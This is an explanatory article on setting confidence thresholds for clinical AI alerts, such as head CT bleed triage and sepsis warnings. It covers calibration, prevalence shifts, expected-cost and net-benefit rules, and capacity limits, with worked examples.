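# Setting confidence thresholds for clinical AI alerts by case type

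## From a model's score to an alert

A clinical alert system is software that scores a case from the patient's scan or medical record and notifies a clinician when the score reaches a set value, called the threshold or operating point. With a lower threshold, the system catches more sick patients but also sends clinicians more alerts about healthy ones.

Radiology departments use such software mostly to find urgent conditions, especially bleeding inside the skull, and a single product now covers many conditions. In January, the vendor Aidoc (2026) announced US clearance for software that looks for 14 acute findings on abdominal CT. In September, Hall (2026) reported the clearance of another company's product in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*. Someone has to choose a threshold for each finding or decide that a shared one is good enough.

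### One head CT, from image to decision

*Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes an 88-year-old woman in Pennsylvania who was taking a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat and had shown changes in her mental state for a week. Her physician first suspected a sedative, but stopping it made no difference, so she had a routine outpatient head CT. Her case was part of a three-month trial at Geisinger, the health system that treated her. Radiologists there typically read scans marked "stat" within an hour, while routine outpatient scans can wait far longer.

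The software first resized her scan to a standard block of 24 slices. A neural network trained on about 37,000 earlier head CTs then scored it, which took 2.3 seconds on average. Her score passed the threshold, so the software changed the scan's label on the radiologists' worklist from "routine" to "stat". A radiologist read it within 39 minutes and found fresh bleeding in the left temporal lobe. Doctors admitted her and reversed the blood thinner, and a scan 36 hours later showed that the bleed had not grown. The Geisinger team thinks the early diagnosis probably prevented a worse outcome, though a single case cannot prove this.

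Before live use, the team set the threshold on 9,499 test scans so that 20% of the scans without bleeding would raise an alert. At that threshold, the software caught 73% of the scans with bleeding. In live use, it raised the priority of 94 of 347 routine scans. Radiologists reported a haemorrhage in 60 of the 94, but only five of those were new. A neuroradiologist later reread the other 34 without knowing why and judged that four probably did show bleeding, so the count of false alerts depended on who read the scans.

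A model's score is not necessarily a probability. The US Food and Drug Administration's clearance documents for a head CT product from Annalise-AI (FDA, 2023) list a threshold of 0.060 for bleeding around the brain's outer lining and 0.323 for bleeding within the brain tissue. These thresholds can't be read as a 6% or 32% chance of a bleed. A score can also measure confidence in an answer, whether that answer is yes or no. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CTs. The software gives a yes or no, then a figure from 50% to 100% for its confidence in that answer, so a confident "no" scores high. Sending every answer below 60% to a radiologist would have added 73 scans to review and caught between three and seven more haemorrhages (the paper's before-and-after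 counts do not agree).

### Four uses of a threshold

In triage, an alert changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but they still read every one. FDA's *Product Classification* limits triage software to prioritising and notifying, so the software may not pass on any other results from its analysis of the image. The Annalise-AI product never lowers a scan's place in the worklist. A missed case therefore waits about as long as it would have without the software, or somewhat longer if scans with false alerts move ahead of it. A false alert interrupts the radiologist and puts a healthy patient's scan ahead of other patients' scans.

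Second-opinion software shows the radiologist a mark on the image or a number beside it while she is deciding. The headings in eCFR's *Title 21* show that US rules place software for detection and diagnosis in separate device classes from triage software. A false alert from second-opinion software can waste time, and a reader who believes it may also order another scan or a biopsy. A missed case may reassure a reader who would otherwise have looked harder. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) uses the usual term, automation bias, for uncritical acceptance of a machine's output.

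A tool meant for one of these uses can easily end up serving the other. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) studied a triage tool at a trauma centre in Melbourne. The tool ran on separate computers in the reading rooms instead of on each radiologist's own workstation, and radiologists began consulting it after they had read the scan. They were then using it as a second opinion, although nobody had chosen its threshold for that purpose.

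Rule-out uses the low end of the scale, where a low score means a scan gets less human reading or none. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Danish study of how many unremarkable images, among 1,961 patients' chest X-rays, could safely get an automatic report. Missed cases are most dangerous in rule-out, because a radiologist may never read the scan and the patient goes home with a normal result. After a false alert, a radiologist just reads a scan they would have read anyway. Rule-out thresholds therefore have to be very low. Using rule-out for chest X-rays is still disputed. RSNA reported that after a debate on the question, 31.6% of those who responded agreed with the radiologist Saurabh Jha that AI can report these images on its own.

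Ward alert software recalculates a score from the patient's record as vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders arrive, and warns a nurse or doctor of problems such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or a dangerous prescription. Each alert interrupts other work, because staff are not reading them from a queue. Alerts can also recur, and software that scores a patient every hour for three days has 72 chances to be wrong. A false alert may lead to blood tests and antibiotics that the patient does not need, and a long run of false alerts may cause alert fatigue, in which staff respond less well to alerts. If the software misses a case, staff may not notice the problem until hours later, during their ordinary monitoring.

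### Counting right and wrong alerts

In an invented batch of 1,000 head CTs, 20 show a bleed. The prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, is 2%. Sensitivity is the share of those 20 scans that raise an alert, and specificity is the share of the other 980 that raise none. The alert rate is the share of all 1,000 scans that raise an alert. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct.

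| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Correct alerts | 19 | 17 |
| Missed cases | 1 | 3 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 29 |
| All alerts | 117 | about 46 |
| Alert rate | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| PPV | 16% | 37% |

Raising the threshold gives radiologists about 69 fewer false alerts but misses two more bleeds, so it avoids roughly 34 false alerts for each extra missed bleed. That may be a fair tradeoff in triage, because a radiologist still reads the two scans later, but it would be a poor one in rule-out, where nobody reads them.

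At the lower threshold, five alerts in six are wrong despite a specificity of 90%, because healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by 49 to 1. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the same specificity, 89.7%, and a sensitivity of 98.1% on 432 real head CTs from a trauma emergency department. The PPV in that study was 56.7%, compared with about 17% here, mostly because 12% of its scans showed a bleed, while only 2% of scans here are diseased.

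People often confuse these measures. Singapore General Hospital runs a tool that texts the neuroradiologist and the attending doctor when it suspects a bleed. The hospital put the tool's sensitivity at 93.1%, which means that 6.9% of bleeds raised no alert. At about 50 head CTs a day, a tenth of them with bleeding, the tool would miss a case roughly every three days. The Straits Times' *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* told readers instead that 6.9% of the alerts were false, a share that cannot be calculated from sensitivity alone.

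Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, regard PPV as closer to the clinician's problem than sensitivity. Sensitivity is calculated among patients already known to have the condition, but a radiologist looking at an alert has to judge whether the patient has it.

### The ROC curve, and what its area leaves out

Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy cases that raise an alert (100% minus specificity). Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The two thresholds in the table are points on one such curve, one at a false-positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 95%, the other at 3% and 85%.

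The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks cases. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The Geisinger model reached 0.846.

A good area under the curve does not determine the threshold, because the area describes the whole curve and a hospital has to work at one point on it. Van Calster and colleagues show that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the area, unchanged. But a surgeon who operates when the risk reaches 10% would then turn away even the patients at highest risk.

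The curve also doesn't show prevalence. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed instead of 20, with the same two points to choose from. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower would then find 20 more bleeds and add 56 false alerts. That is fewer than three false alerts for each extra bleed found, compared with 34 before, so the sensible choice of threshold may well change even though the curve does not.

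One common shortcut is to pick the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the example, the index is 0.85 at the lower threshold and 0.82 at the higher, so this method selects the lower one whether 2% or 20% of patients are bleeding. Van Calster and colleagues reject the method because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They also reject fixed targets such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because these can lead to very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. They argue that the choice must be based on the medical consequences of right and wrong classifications, which vary with the patient, health system and clinician.

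### Why case types might need different thresholds

Prevalence varies considerably within a single hospital. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (2025), 38.4% of patients with major head trauma had a haemorrhage, against 9.6% of those with minor trauma. In Melbourne, Zia and colleagues found haemorrhage in 6.3% of emergency scans and 30.3% of inpatient scans. Specificity was about 97% in both groups, but PPV was 64.8% for emergency scans and 93.4% for inpatient scans, so an alert on an inpatient scan was more likely to be correct.

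The harm of a miss varies too. Bleeding into the space around the brain without any injury often means a burst aneurysm, and Tombach and colleagues note that it typically calls for a further scan of the blood vessels. In triage, harm also depends on how long an unflagged scan would wait. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, compared 1,829 flagged head CTs with 6,894 unflagged ones. Radiologists opened the flagged scans about 604 minutes sooner among outpatients and 12.5 minutes sooner in the emergency department, where the difference could have been due to chance. Flagged and unflagged patients differ in other ways, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Still, an alert adds little when someone is about to read the scan anyway.

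Checking time is the least studied of the four reasons in this literature. A radiologist can see a large clot at a glance, but may have to go back through the slices and the patient's earlier scans to check a suspected trace of blood beside a calcified membrane. An alert can also be correct and still waste time. Most of the flagged scans in Melbourne came from inpatients, often to follow up bleeds that the doctors already knew about. The vendor responded by adding a "follow-up" label for patients flagged in the previous seven days, which dealt with this case type without changing the threshold.

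Finally, a model may separate sick from well better in one case type than in another. In the Annalise-AI documents, a threshold of 0.060 on thin-slice scans gave 91.4% sensitivity and 86.7% specificity for bleeding around the brain's outer lining (subdural or epidural). Raising the threshold to 0.101 gave 89.1% and 94.9%, and 0.136 gave 86.5% and 96.9%. For subarachnoid bleeding, the 0.060 threshold gave 93.9% sensitivity and 96.5% specificity, both higher than for subdural and epidural bleeding at that threshold. On thicker slices, the same threshold caught only 82.4% of subdural and epidural bleeds, though the two sets of scans may have differed in other respects. US rules partly address this variation. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* calls for test results broken down by factors such as lesion characteristics, disease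 stage and imaging equipment.

When a model separates patients with and without a disease poorly, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. The Melbourne software detected only 7 of 13 haemorrhages in outpatients, and Zia and colleagues suspect this was partly because older bleeds look different on CT. Thirteen cases are also far too few for tuning a threshold. The 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity ran from 25% to 81%, and dividing the patients further leaves fewer diseased cases in each group.

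False alerts accumulate when a product looks for many findings. Aidoc claims a mean specificity of 98% across 11 newly cleared findings. If the errors were independent, about 20% of scans free of all 11 would raise at least one false alert (1 − 0.98¹¹). Errors probably cluster on the same difficult scans, which would lower that figure. But a threshold that seems strict for one finding may be too loose when ten others send alerts to the same worklist.

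### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical methods can derive the best threshold from stated costs and probabilities, but the result is only as reliable as those inputs. Queue models estimate how long patients wait when alerts change the order in which cases are read, based on assumptions about arrivals and staffing.

Retrospective tests run software over stored scans. They are the easiest way to compare separate thresholds with a shared one, because any number of thresholds can be tried on the same patients, but nobody acts on the alerts. Errors in the reference diagnosis also affect the results. Tombach and colleagues used the radiology report as the reference and rechecked only the scans where the software and the report disagreed, so a bleed that both missed was recorded as a healthy scan.

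Reader experiments show how clinicians respond to right and wrong alerts when they know they are in a study. Prospective trials can measure the effect on actual care, but usually for only one or two thresholds because each is expensive to test. Surveys record what staff think of the alerts, and case reports show that a particular failure can happen but not how often.

Records of deployed systems show effects that accuracy figures don't measure. The Melbourne software had an overall PPV of 82%, yet the average time to a finished report on scans with bleeding rose from 66.7 minutes before installation to 80.0 after. The alerts may not have caused the delay, since reports on scans without bleeding slowed down even more. Emergency physicians there were already telling radiologists whose scans to read first, and nine of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey never used the software.

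## How calibration, error costs and limited time determine a threshold

A radiology department that wants to check every scan with at least a 5% chance of a bleed needs calibrated software, meaning that about one in twenty of the scans it scores at 5% has a bleed. The thresholds in Annalise-AI's clearance documents are not probabilities in this sense, and neither are the raw outputs of most neural networks. Once the scores are calibrated, the choice of threshold depends on how much harm a false alert does and how much a correct one helps.

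### Checking calibration

A score is calibrated if about 10% of the cases scored 10% have the disease, about 30% of the cases scored 30%, and so on. To check this, an analyst sorts the cases by score, divides them into perhaps ten equal groups, and plots the share with the disease in each group against the group's average score. If the model is calibrated, the points on this calibration plot lie on the diagonal. Points above it mean the scores are too low.

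Van Calster and colleagues drew such a plot for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model predicted. Almost the whole curve lay above the diagonal. ADNEX still ranked the women well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number, the average gap between score and observed share, weighted by group size. Suppose 800 scans have an average score of 5%, but only 1% of them show disease. Another 200 have an average score of 40%, and 25% of them show disease. The gaps are 4 and 15 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 15, or 6.2 points. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot because the ECE can be the same whether the scores are too high or too low, and it changes with how the cases are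 grouped.

A small gap between predicted and actual risk can matter more than a large one. In the example, a department with a 5% threshold would be checking scans that have only a 1% chance of disease. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a single threshold needs good calibration only around that threshold, so that a case's actual risk falls on the same side of it as the case's score. They also note that a forecast giving every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless.

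An overall calibration plot can hide errors in particular case types. Suppose 10% of all scans scored 10% show a bleed, but the share is 5% among emergency patients and 20% among inpatients. The model is calibrated overall but overestimates the risk for emergency patients and underestimates it for inpatients. A 10% threshold would then raise unjustified alerts on some emergency scans and miss some inpatient scans that warrant an alert. Plotting each case type separately reveals these errors. Van Calster and colleagues made separate plots for women before and after menopause.

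### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Stretching, squeezing or shifting a model's scores doesn't change the area under the ROC curve as long as the scores stay in the same order. Training often distorts scores in this way. Flores and colleagues note that developers deliberately train many medical models on data with a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than a clinic would see. The classifiers in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) used class weights that made a rare finding count as much in training as its absence. Their scores should be roughly what they would be if half of all patients had the finding, which overstates the risk for almost everyone.

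Scores can also be far too low. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026) tested two models on head CT slices, 242 of which contained a lesion. One model scored every lesion slice at 0.19 or below under all test settings, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed them all. Yet at some settings its scores were still useful for ranking slices by how likely they were to contain a lesion.

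Several standard methods correct miscalibrated scores, and each needs cases with known diagnoses. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from the log-odds of the score, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. The corrected log-odds are a × (original log-odds) + b. The parameter b moves every score up or down, and a spreads the scores out or draws them together.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single adjustable number, T. Values of T above 1 pull every probability towards 50%, which suits a model that is too confident in both directions. However, temperature scaling cannot lower all the scores of a model that overstates everyone's risk.

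Isotonic regression maps scores to probabilities without assuming a formula. It orders the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the disease rate falls as the score rises, until the rate never falls from one group to the next. Each group's disease rate then becomes the new probability for its cases. This method can correct irregular errors, but it needs more cases because each probability is estimated only from the cases in its group.

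These methods change who gets an alert at a given probability, but they don't make a model better at separating sick from healthy patients, because they leave the cases in the same order (isotonic regression may create ties). When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX with a method similar to Platt scaling, its sensitivity rose, but its specificity and overall accuracy fell, even though the probabilities were closer to the truth. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal errors, so it gave too little weight to the extra cancers found relative to the extra operations.

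### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a patient has probability p of having the disease. If the patient has it, an alert brings a benefit B compared with no alert. If the patient is healthy, the alert brings a cost C. An alert is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

B is the difference between finding the disease and missing it, so it already includes the harm of a missed case.

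Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit this rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. The patient may be sick or healthy, and treated or untreated, which gives four possible outcomes. The benefit, B, is how much treatment improves the value of the outcome for a sick patient, and the harm, H, is how much it reduces that value for a healthy one. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), the same formula with H in place of C.

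In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders the test between the two, and treats at once above the higher one. An alert that sends a radiologist to look at a scan is closer to ordering a test than to treating. An unnecessary look does far less harm than unnecessary treatment, so the threshold for an alert should usually be much lower than the threshold for treatment.

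With a threshold of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, so the department accepts up to 19 false alerts for each correct one. Clinicians use ADNEX to help decide whether a woman should have advanced or conservative surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for this decision. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two.

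These ratios apply to patients right at the threshold. Patients with higher scores are more often ill, so a smaller share of all alerts is false. At the commonly recommended ADNEX threshold of 10%, surgeons accept nine false positives per true positive among patients right at that threshold, but the validation data contained 164 false positives and 414 true positives in total.

For the invented batch of 1,000 head CTs, the rule also favors the lower threshold only if each additional bleed found outweighs the roughly 34 extra false alerts that come with it, which corresponds to a probability threshold below about 2.8%.

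If the scores are calibrated within each case type, and B and C are the same for all of them, the same threshold is best for every case type, even if prevalence varies. A patient with a 5% risk needs the same decision in the emergency department as on a ward. Separate probability thresholds make sense only when a missed case or a false alert has worse consequences in one case type than in another.

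### Correcting for a different prevalence

In practice, scores are rarely calibrated within each case type, most often because prevalence differs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has the disease equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a factor for how much more likely the scan is in a sick patient than in a healthy one. If only the prevalence changes, that factor stays the same, so the corrected odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old prevalence odds.

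If a model calibrated in a hospital where 25% of patients have the disease is moved to a clinic where 2.5% do, its scores need correcting for the lower prevalence. The prevalence odds fall from 0.25/0.75, or 0.333, to 0.025/0.975, or 0.0256, a ratio of about 0.077. A score of 50% means odds of 1, so multiplying by this ratio gives corrected odds of 0.077, or a probability of about 7%.

The clinic could instead leave the scores uncorrected and raise the threshold to about 41% to check patients with at least a 5% risk. If it kept the threshold at 5%, it would check patients whose real risk was as low as about 0.4%. The same arithmetic works between case types in one hospital, provided the model's score doesn't already account for case type.

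The correction assumes that sick patients get the same spread of scores in both places, and that healthy patients do too. It fails if the new clinic sees the disease at an earlier stage, uses different scanners or defines the disease differently. Adjusting for prevalence would not help with the older bleeds that the Melbourne software may have missed in outpatients. The correction also requires scores that were already calibrated and an estimate of the new prevalence.

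In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues measured how much the correction helps. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy, and calibrated them on development data. They then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and temperature scaling alone was not enough to repair it. Adding a shift term and weighting the cases by the expected prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero. On the two-class tasks, basing decisions on the corrected scores instead of the original ones lowered the expected cost by 25% on average.

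Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the new prevalence. But Godau and colleagues created the shift by resampling images from the same source, so it did not change how sick or healthy patients looked. The correction assumes this, so their results show how well it works when that assumption holds. They also looked at 53 papers that had used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

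### Thresholds that failed to transfer

In practice, moving a model to another hospital changes more than the prevalence. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They kept the thresholds tuned on NIH data. At Stanford, one network's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, so it detected only one of the 121 X-rays that showed it. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The area under the curve stayed above 0.82 for both findings, so the network still generally scored patients with each finding higher than those without it. The other network detected no oedema, although its sensitivity for collapsed lung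 tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

Prevalence alone cannot explain these changes. Oedema appeared in about 2% of the NIH test images and 17% of the Stanford images, but sensitivity depends only on the scores of patients who have the finding. If those patients had received similar scores at Stanford, sensitivity would have stayed about the same. Among Stanford X-rays with a recorded view, 84% were taken from front to back, compared with 38% at NIH. This view is common for patients too ill to stand. The NIH diagnoses also came from text mining of radiology reports, while panels of radiologists made the Stanford diagnoses. The study doesn't separate these causes.

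Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, found a similar problem within one public collection of children's chest X-rays. They fitted thresholds and temperatures for nine networks on images held back from the training pool, then applied them to the collection's official test images. Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it increased ECE in 9 of 26 runs. The thresholds were too low for the test images, on which the eight pretrained networks had sensitivities of at least 96% for pneumonia but specificities of only 56% to 67%.

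Vangala and colleagues then set the threshold so that the share of test images that triggered alerts matched the expected prevalence. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.787 to 0.863. The best possible threshold, chosen using the true labels, gave 0.870. They don't recommend matching alerts to prevalence as a general method, because a hospital may not have a reliable estimate of prevalence. The method also builds in a value judgement, because if the number of alerts equals the number of sick patients, there must be as many false alerts as missed cases.

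Thresholds can be stable when the images come from the same source. *CARE-X* (2026) describes a radiology model whose developers chose thresholds for individual findings on the same 1,047 X-rays they used to evaluate it. To check these thresholds, they repeatedly chose new ones on two-thirds of the images and tested them on the remaining third. Sensitivity and specificity moved by no more than 3.8 percentage points for the four findings checked, with the largest change for the rarest, free air in the abdomen. The developers left out badly placed tubes and lines because 38 examples were too few for a stable threshold. The check addresses the risk of fitting a threshold too closely to one sample, but it does not show whether the threshold would work at another hospital. To test that, a department needs its own scans with known diagnoses, and Godau and colleagues consider such local validation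 indispensable even after a prevalence correction.

### Youden's index, target sensitivity and net benefit

Many developers choose a threshold without stating any costs, commonly by maximising Youden's index. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this index still implies a cost ratio. When a slightly lower threshold adds both correct and false alerts, the correct ones raise sensitivity by their share of all sick patients, and the false ones lower specificity by their share of all healthy patients. The index gives these changes equal weight, so when healthy patients outnumber sick ones by three to one, it counts one missed case as equal to three false alerts.

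Under the expected-cost rule, maximising Youden's index amounts to setting the probability threshold equal to the prevalence. The relative weight of the two errors then depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 25%, one missed case counts as much as three false alerts. At 2%, it counts as much as 49 false alerts, and at 75%, one false alert counts as much as three missed cases.

Smits doubts that an oncologist would care less about a missed lung cancer in a man than in a woman just because men get the disease more often. He objects to using the index by default but accepts it in some settings, such as screening for a rare disease. A positive result there may only send someone to a doctor, so it is sensible to weigh missed cases heavily.

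Another common method is to fix a target sensitivity. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* used a target of 80%, setting each classifier's threshold so that a fifth of the positive validation images scored below it. The target doesn't limit the number of false alerts, so a weak model can meet it by flagging nearly everything. In the head CT study, the researchers chose thresholds that kept at least 90% sensitivity on validation data. On the test slices, the model with the very low scores caught every lesion, but its specificity was about 1%.

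*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancer in endoscopy images of the gullet, with 100 negative images for each positive one. The organisers scored entries partly on PPV at 90% sensitivity. During development, one team's model had an area under the curve of 0.78 but a PPV of about 1%, the same as if it had flagged every image.

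Gaining the last few points of sensitivity can also add many more false alerts per extra case found than gaining the earlier ones. Based on FDA's figures for Annalise-AI on thin-slice scans, if 10% of patients had a subdural or epidural bleed, lowering the threshold from 0.136 to 0.101 would add about 7 false alerts for each extra bleed found. Lowering it again to 0.060 would add about 32 for each extra bleed. Only the second step takes sensitivity above 90%, so a department with a 90% target would have to take it even if finding those extra bleeds didn't justify the added false alerts.

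Net benefit states the price openly. It subtracts false alerts from correct ones after converting them at the rate implied by the threshold, written here as q:

Net benefit = (correct alerts − false alerts × q/(1 − q)) / all patients

At a threshold of 10%, nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert. ADNEX gave 414 correct alerts and 164 false ones among 894 women, so its net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would score 0.43. Compared with that policy, the model spared 296 women with benign tumours advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing those 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers, so the model's overall gain is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers.

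A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both at every threshold from 5% to 40%. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, which applies net benefit to AI mammography screening, traces the formula to an 1884 paper by Peirce.

Ranking options by net benefit requires a value judgement, and the result also depends on calibration. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine false positives, the best cut-off for ADNEX should have been 10%. In the validation data, the weighted total of errors was lowest at 6%, because the model's probabilities were too low. Van Calster and colleagues warn that poor calibration at the threshold can make using a model worse than treating everyone or no one.

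The two thresholds for the invented batch of head CTs, with sensitivities of 95% and 85%, show how the methods differ.

| Method | Choice at 2% prevalence | Choice at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden index | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| At least 90% sensitivity | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| Highest net benefit, with one bleed worth 19 false alerts | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |

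When bleeding becomes ten times as common, only net benefit leads to a different choice. This is because each extra bleed detected then comes with fewer than three false alerts instead of 34, and the department will accept up to 19.

### When checking time is limited

Radiologists have a limited number of minutes, and an alert uses some of them whether it is right or wrong. Suppose every alert takes t minutes to check, a minute of the radiologist's time is worth λ, and a correct alert is worth V. An alert on a patient with probability p then brings an expected gain of p × V and costs λ × t. It is worth raising when:

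p > λt / V

This is still the expected-cost rule. A false alert loses λt, and a correct one gains V − λt because it also takes time. Substituting these values for C and B in C/(C + B) gives λt/V.

If two findings each take 2 minutes to check and a minute is worth 0.5 units, each check takes time worth 1 unit. If a correct alert is worth 100 units for the first finding and 20 for the second, their thresholds are 1% and 5%. A subtle finding that is also worth 100 units but takes 6 minutes to check has a threshold of 3%. The threshold could also depend on seniority, if a trainee needs longer than a consultant to dismiss a false alert.

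Some false alerts also harm the patient, for instance by leading to an unnecessary scan. If that harm is H, the threshold becomes (λt + H)/(V + H). Even a small harm can raise a low threshold several-fold. With H at 5 units, the first finding's threshold rises from 1% to 5.7%, and the second's from 5% to 24%.

The value of a minute depends on what else the radiologist could do with it. A department with a fixed number of minutes can rank possible alerts by p × V/t, the expected value per minute of checking, and work down the list until the time runs out. λ is the expected value per minute of the last alert that fits. Suppose one scan has a 3% chance of the first finding and another has an 8% chance of the second. Checking them yields an expected 1.5 and 0.8 units per minute, respectively, so both are worth checking when a minute is worth 0.5. On a busier day, when a minute is worth 1, the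 thresholds double to 2% and 10%, and only the first scan gets an alert.

A capacity limit can also be a maximum number of alerts. *Partial VOROS* (2025) writes this as true positives plus false positives not exceeding a maximum set by the people who run the service. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that a fixed number of alerts makes the decisions interdependent, so whether one patient gets an alert depends on who else is waiting. Calibration doesn't matter when there is a single finding, because the department can take the highest scores, but it matters with several because scores for different findings have to be comparable.

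*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) shows that the best classifier under a capacity limit follows the ordinary Bayes rule with an altered prevalence. Reducing a department's capacity has the same effect as assuming the disease is rarer than it is, which raises the threshold.

How often a resource limit sets the threshold depends on how tight the limit is. In *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), the limit set the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 combinations of models, datasets and settings. Without it, the preferred thresholds would have required nearly four times the available resources. The researchers chose how scarce to make those resources, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often limits set thresholds in hospitals.

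Sepsis alerts show why a hospital can't always pick the best cases from a list. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital system's proposed workflow, in which one physician assistant can monitor only a fixed number of patients per shift. Newly flagged patients compete with patients already under treatment for those places, which are filled first come, first served. A patient at moderate risk early in the shift can take a place that a sicker patient needs later. The threshold has to be high enough to keep places free, so it depends on waiting time as well as probability and value.

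### Why equal sensitivity usually wastes time

A department can sometimes find more cases with the same number of checks by setting different sensitivities for different findings, even if a single sensitivity seems fairer. Suppose it sets 90% for two findings that are equally serious and take equally long to check, with 100 cases of each per month. The model distinguishes the first finding well, so raising its sensitivity to 95% would find five more cases and add 50 alerts. The second is harder to distinguish, and lowering its sensitivity to 88% would lose two cases and remove 50 alerts. Both changes together would find three more cases per month with the same number of checks.

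Time is best used when the last minute spent checking alerts for each finding brings the same expected value. Sensitivity will then usually differ between findings, because they differ in how well the model distinguishes cases with the finding from cases without it, how long alerts take to check and how much a correct alert is worth.

The argument is weaker when the case types are groups of people. Patients may reasonably object to a system that misses more disease in their group, even if it finds more disease overall. Even with calibrated scores, a single threshold will generally give different sensitivities in groups that differ in prevalence or range of disease. A hospital can choose to equalize sensitivity if it accepts extra false alerts or fewer cases found in total. Flores and colleagues note that calibration is fundamentally incompatible with some other definitions of fairness.

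### Disputed values

These formulas depend on V and λ, which nobody knows. The clinicians who gave ADNEX thresholds from 5% to 40% implied that correctly treating one cancer justifies anywhere from 1.5 to 19 unnecessary operations. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* converts health into money by putting a price on each year of life in good health, but people disagree about that price too. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* relies on clinicians' intuition instead. It notes that they may treat suspected malaria at a fairly low probability because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

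The formula can also go wrong when its inputs overlap. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not widely used the threshold model because its results seemed implausibly far from the thresholds doctors apply in practice. They give double counting as one reason. If doctors define a recurrent blood clot by the event that treatment should prevent, the risk of a clot is counted in both the probability and the benefit. Their version of the model also weights harm differently for each patient, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high.

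Smits points out that any cut-off is optimal for some ratio of costs, so a department that uses a threshold is already acting on such a ratio, even if it avoids the question of values. It can work out the implied value of a correct alert by dividing the time per check by the threshold. With 2-minute checks, a 5% threshold implies that a correct alert is worth 40 minutes of a radiologist's time, and a 1% threshold implies 200 minutes. Radiologists may have no opinion about V, but they can probably say whether they would spend more than three hours checking alerts to find one more patient with a particular condition.

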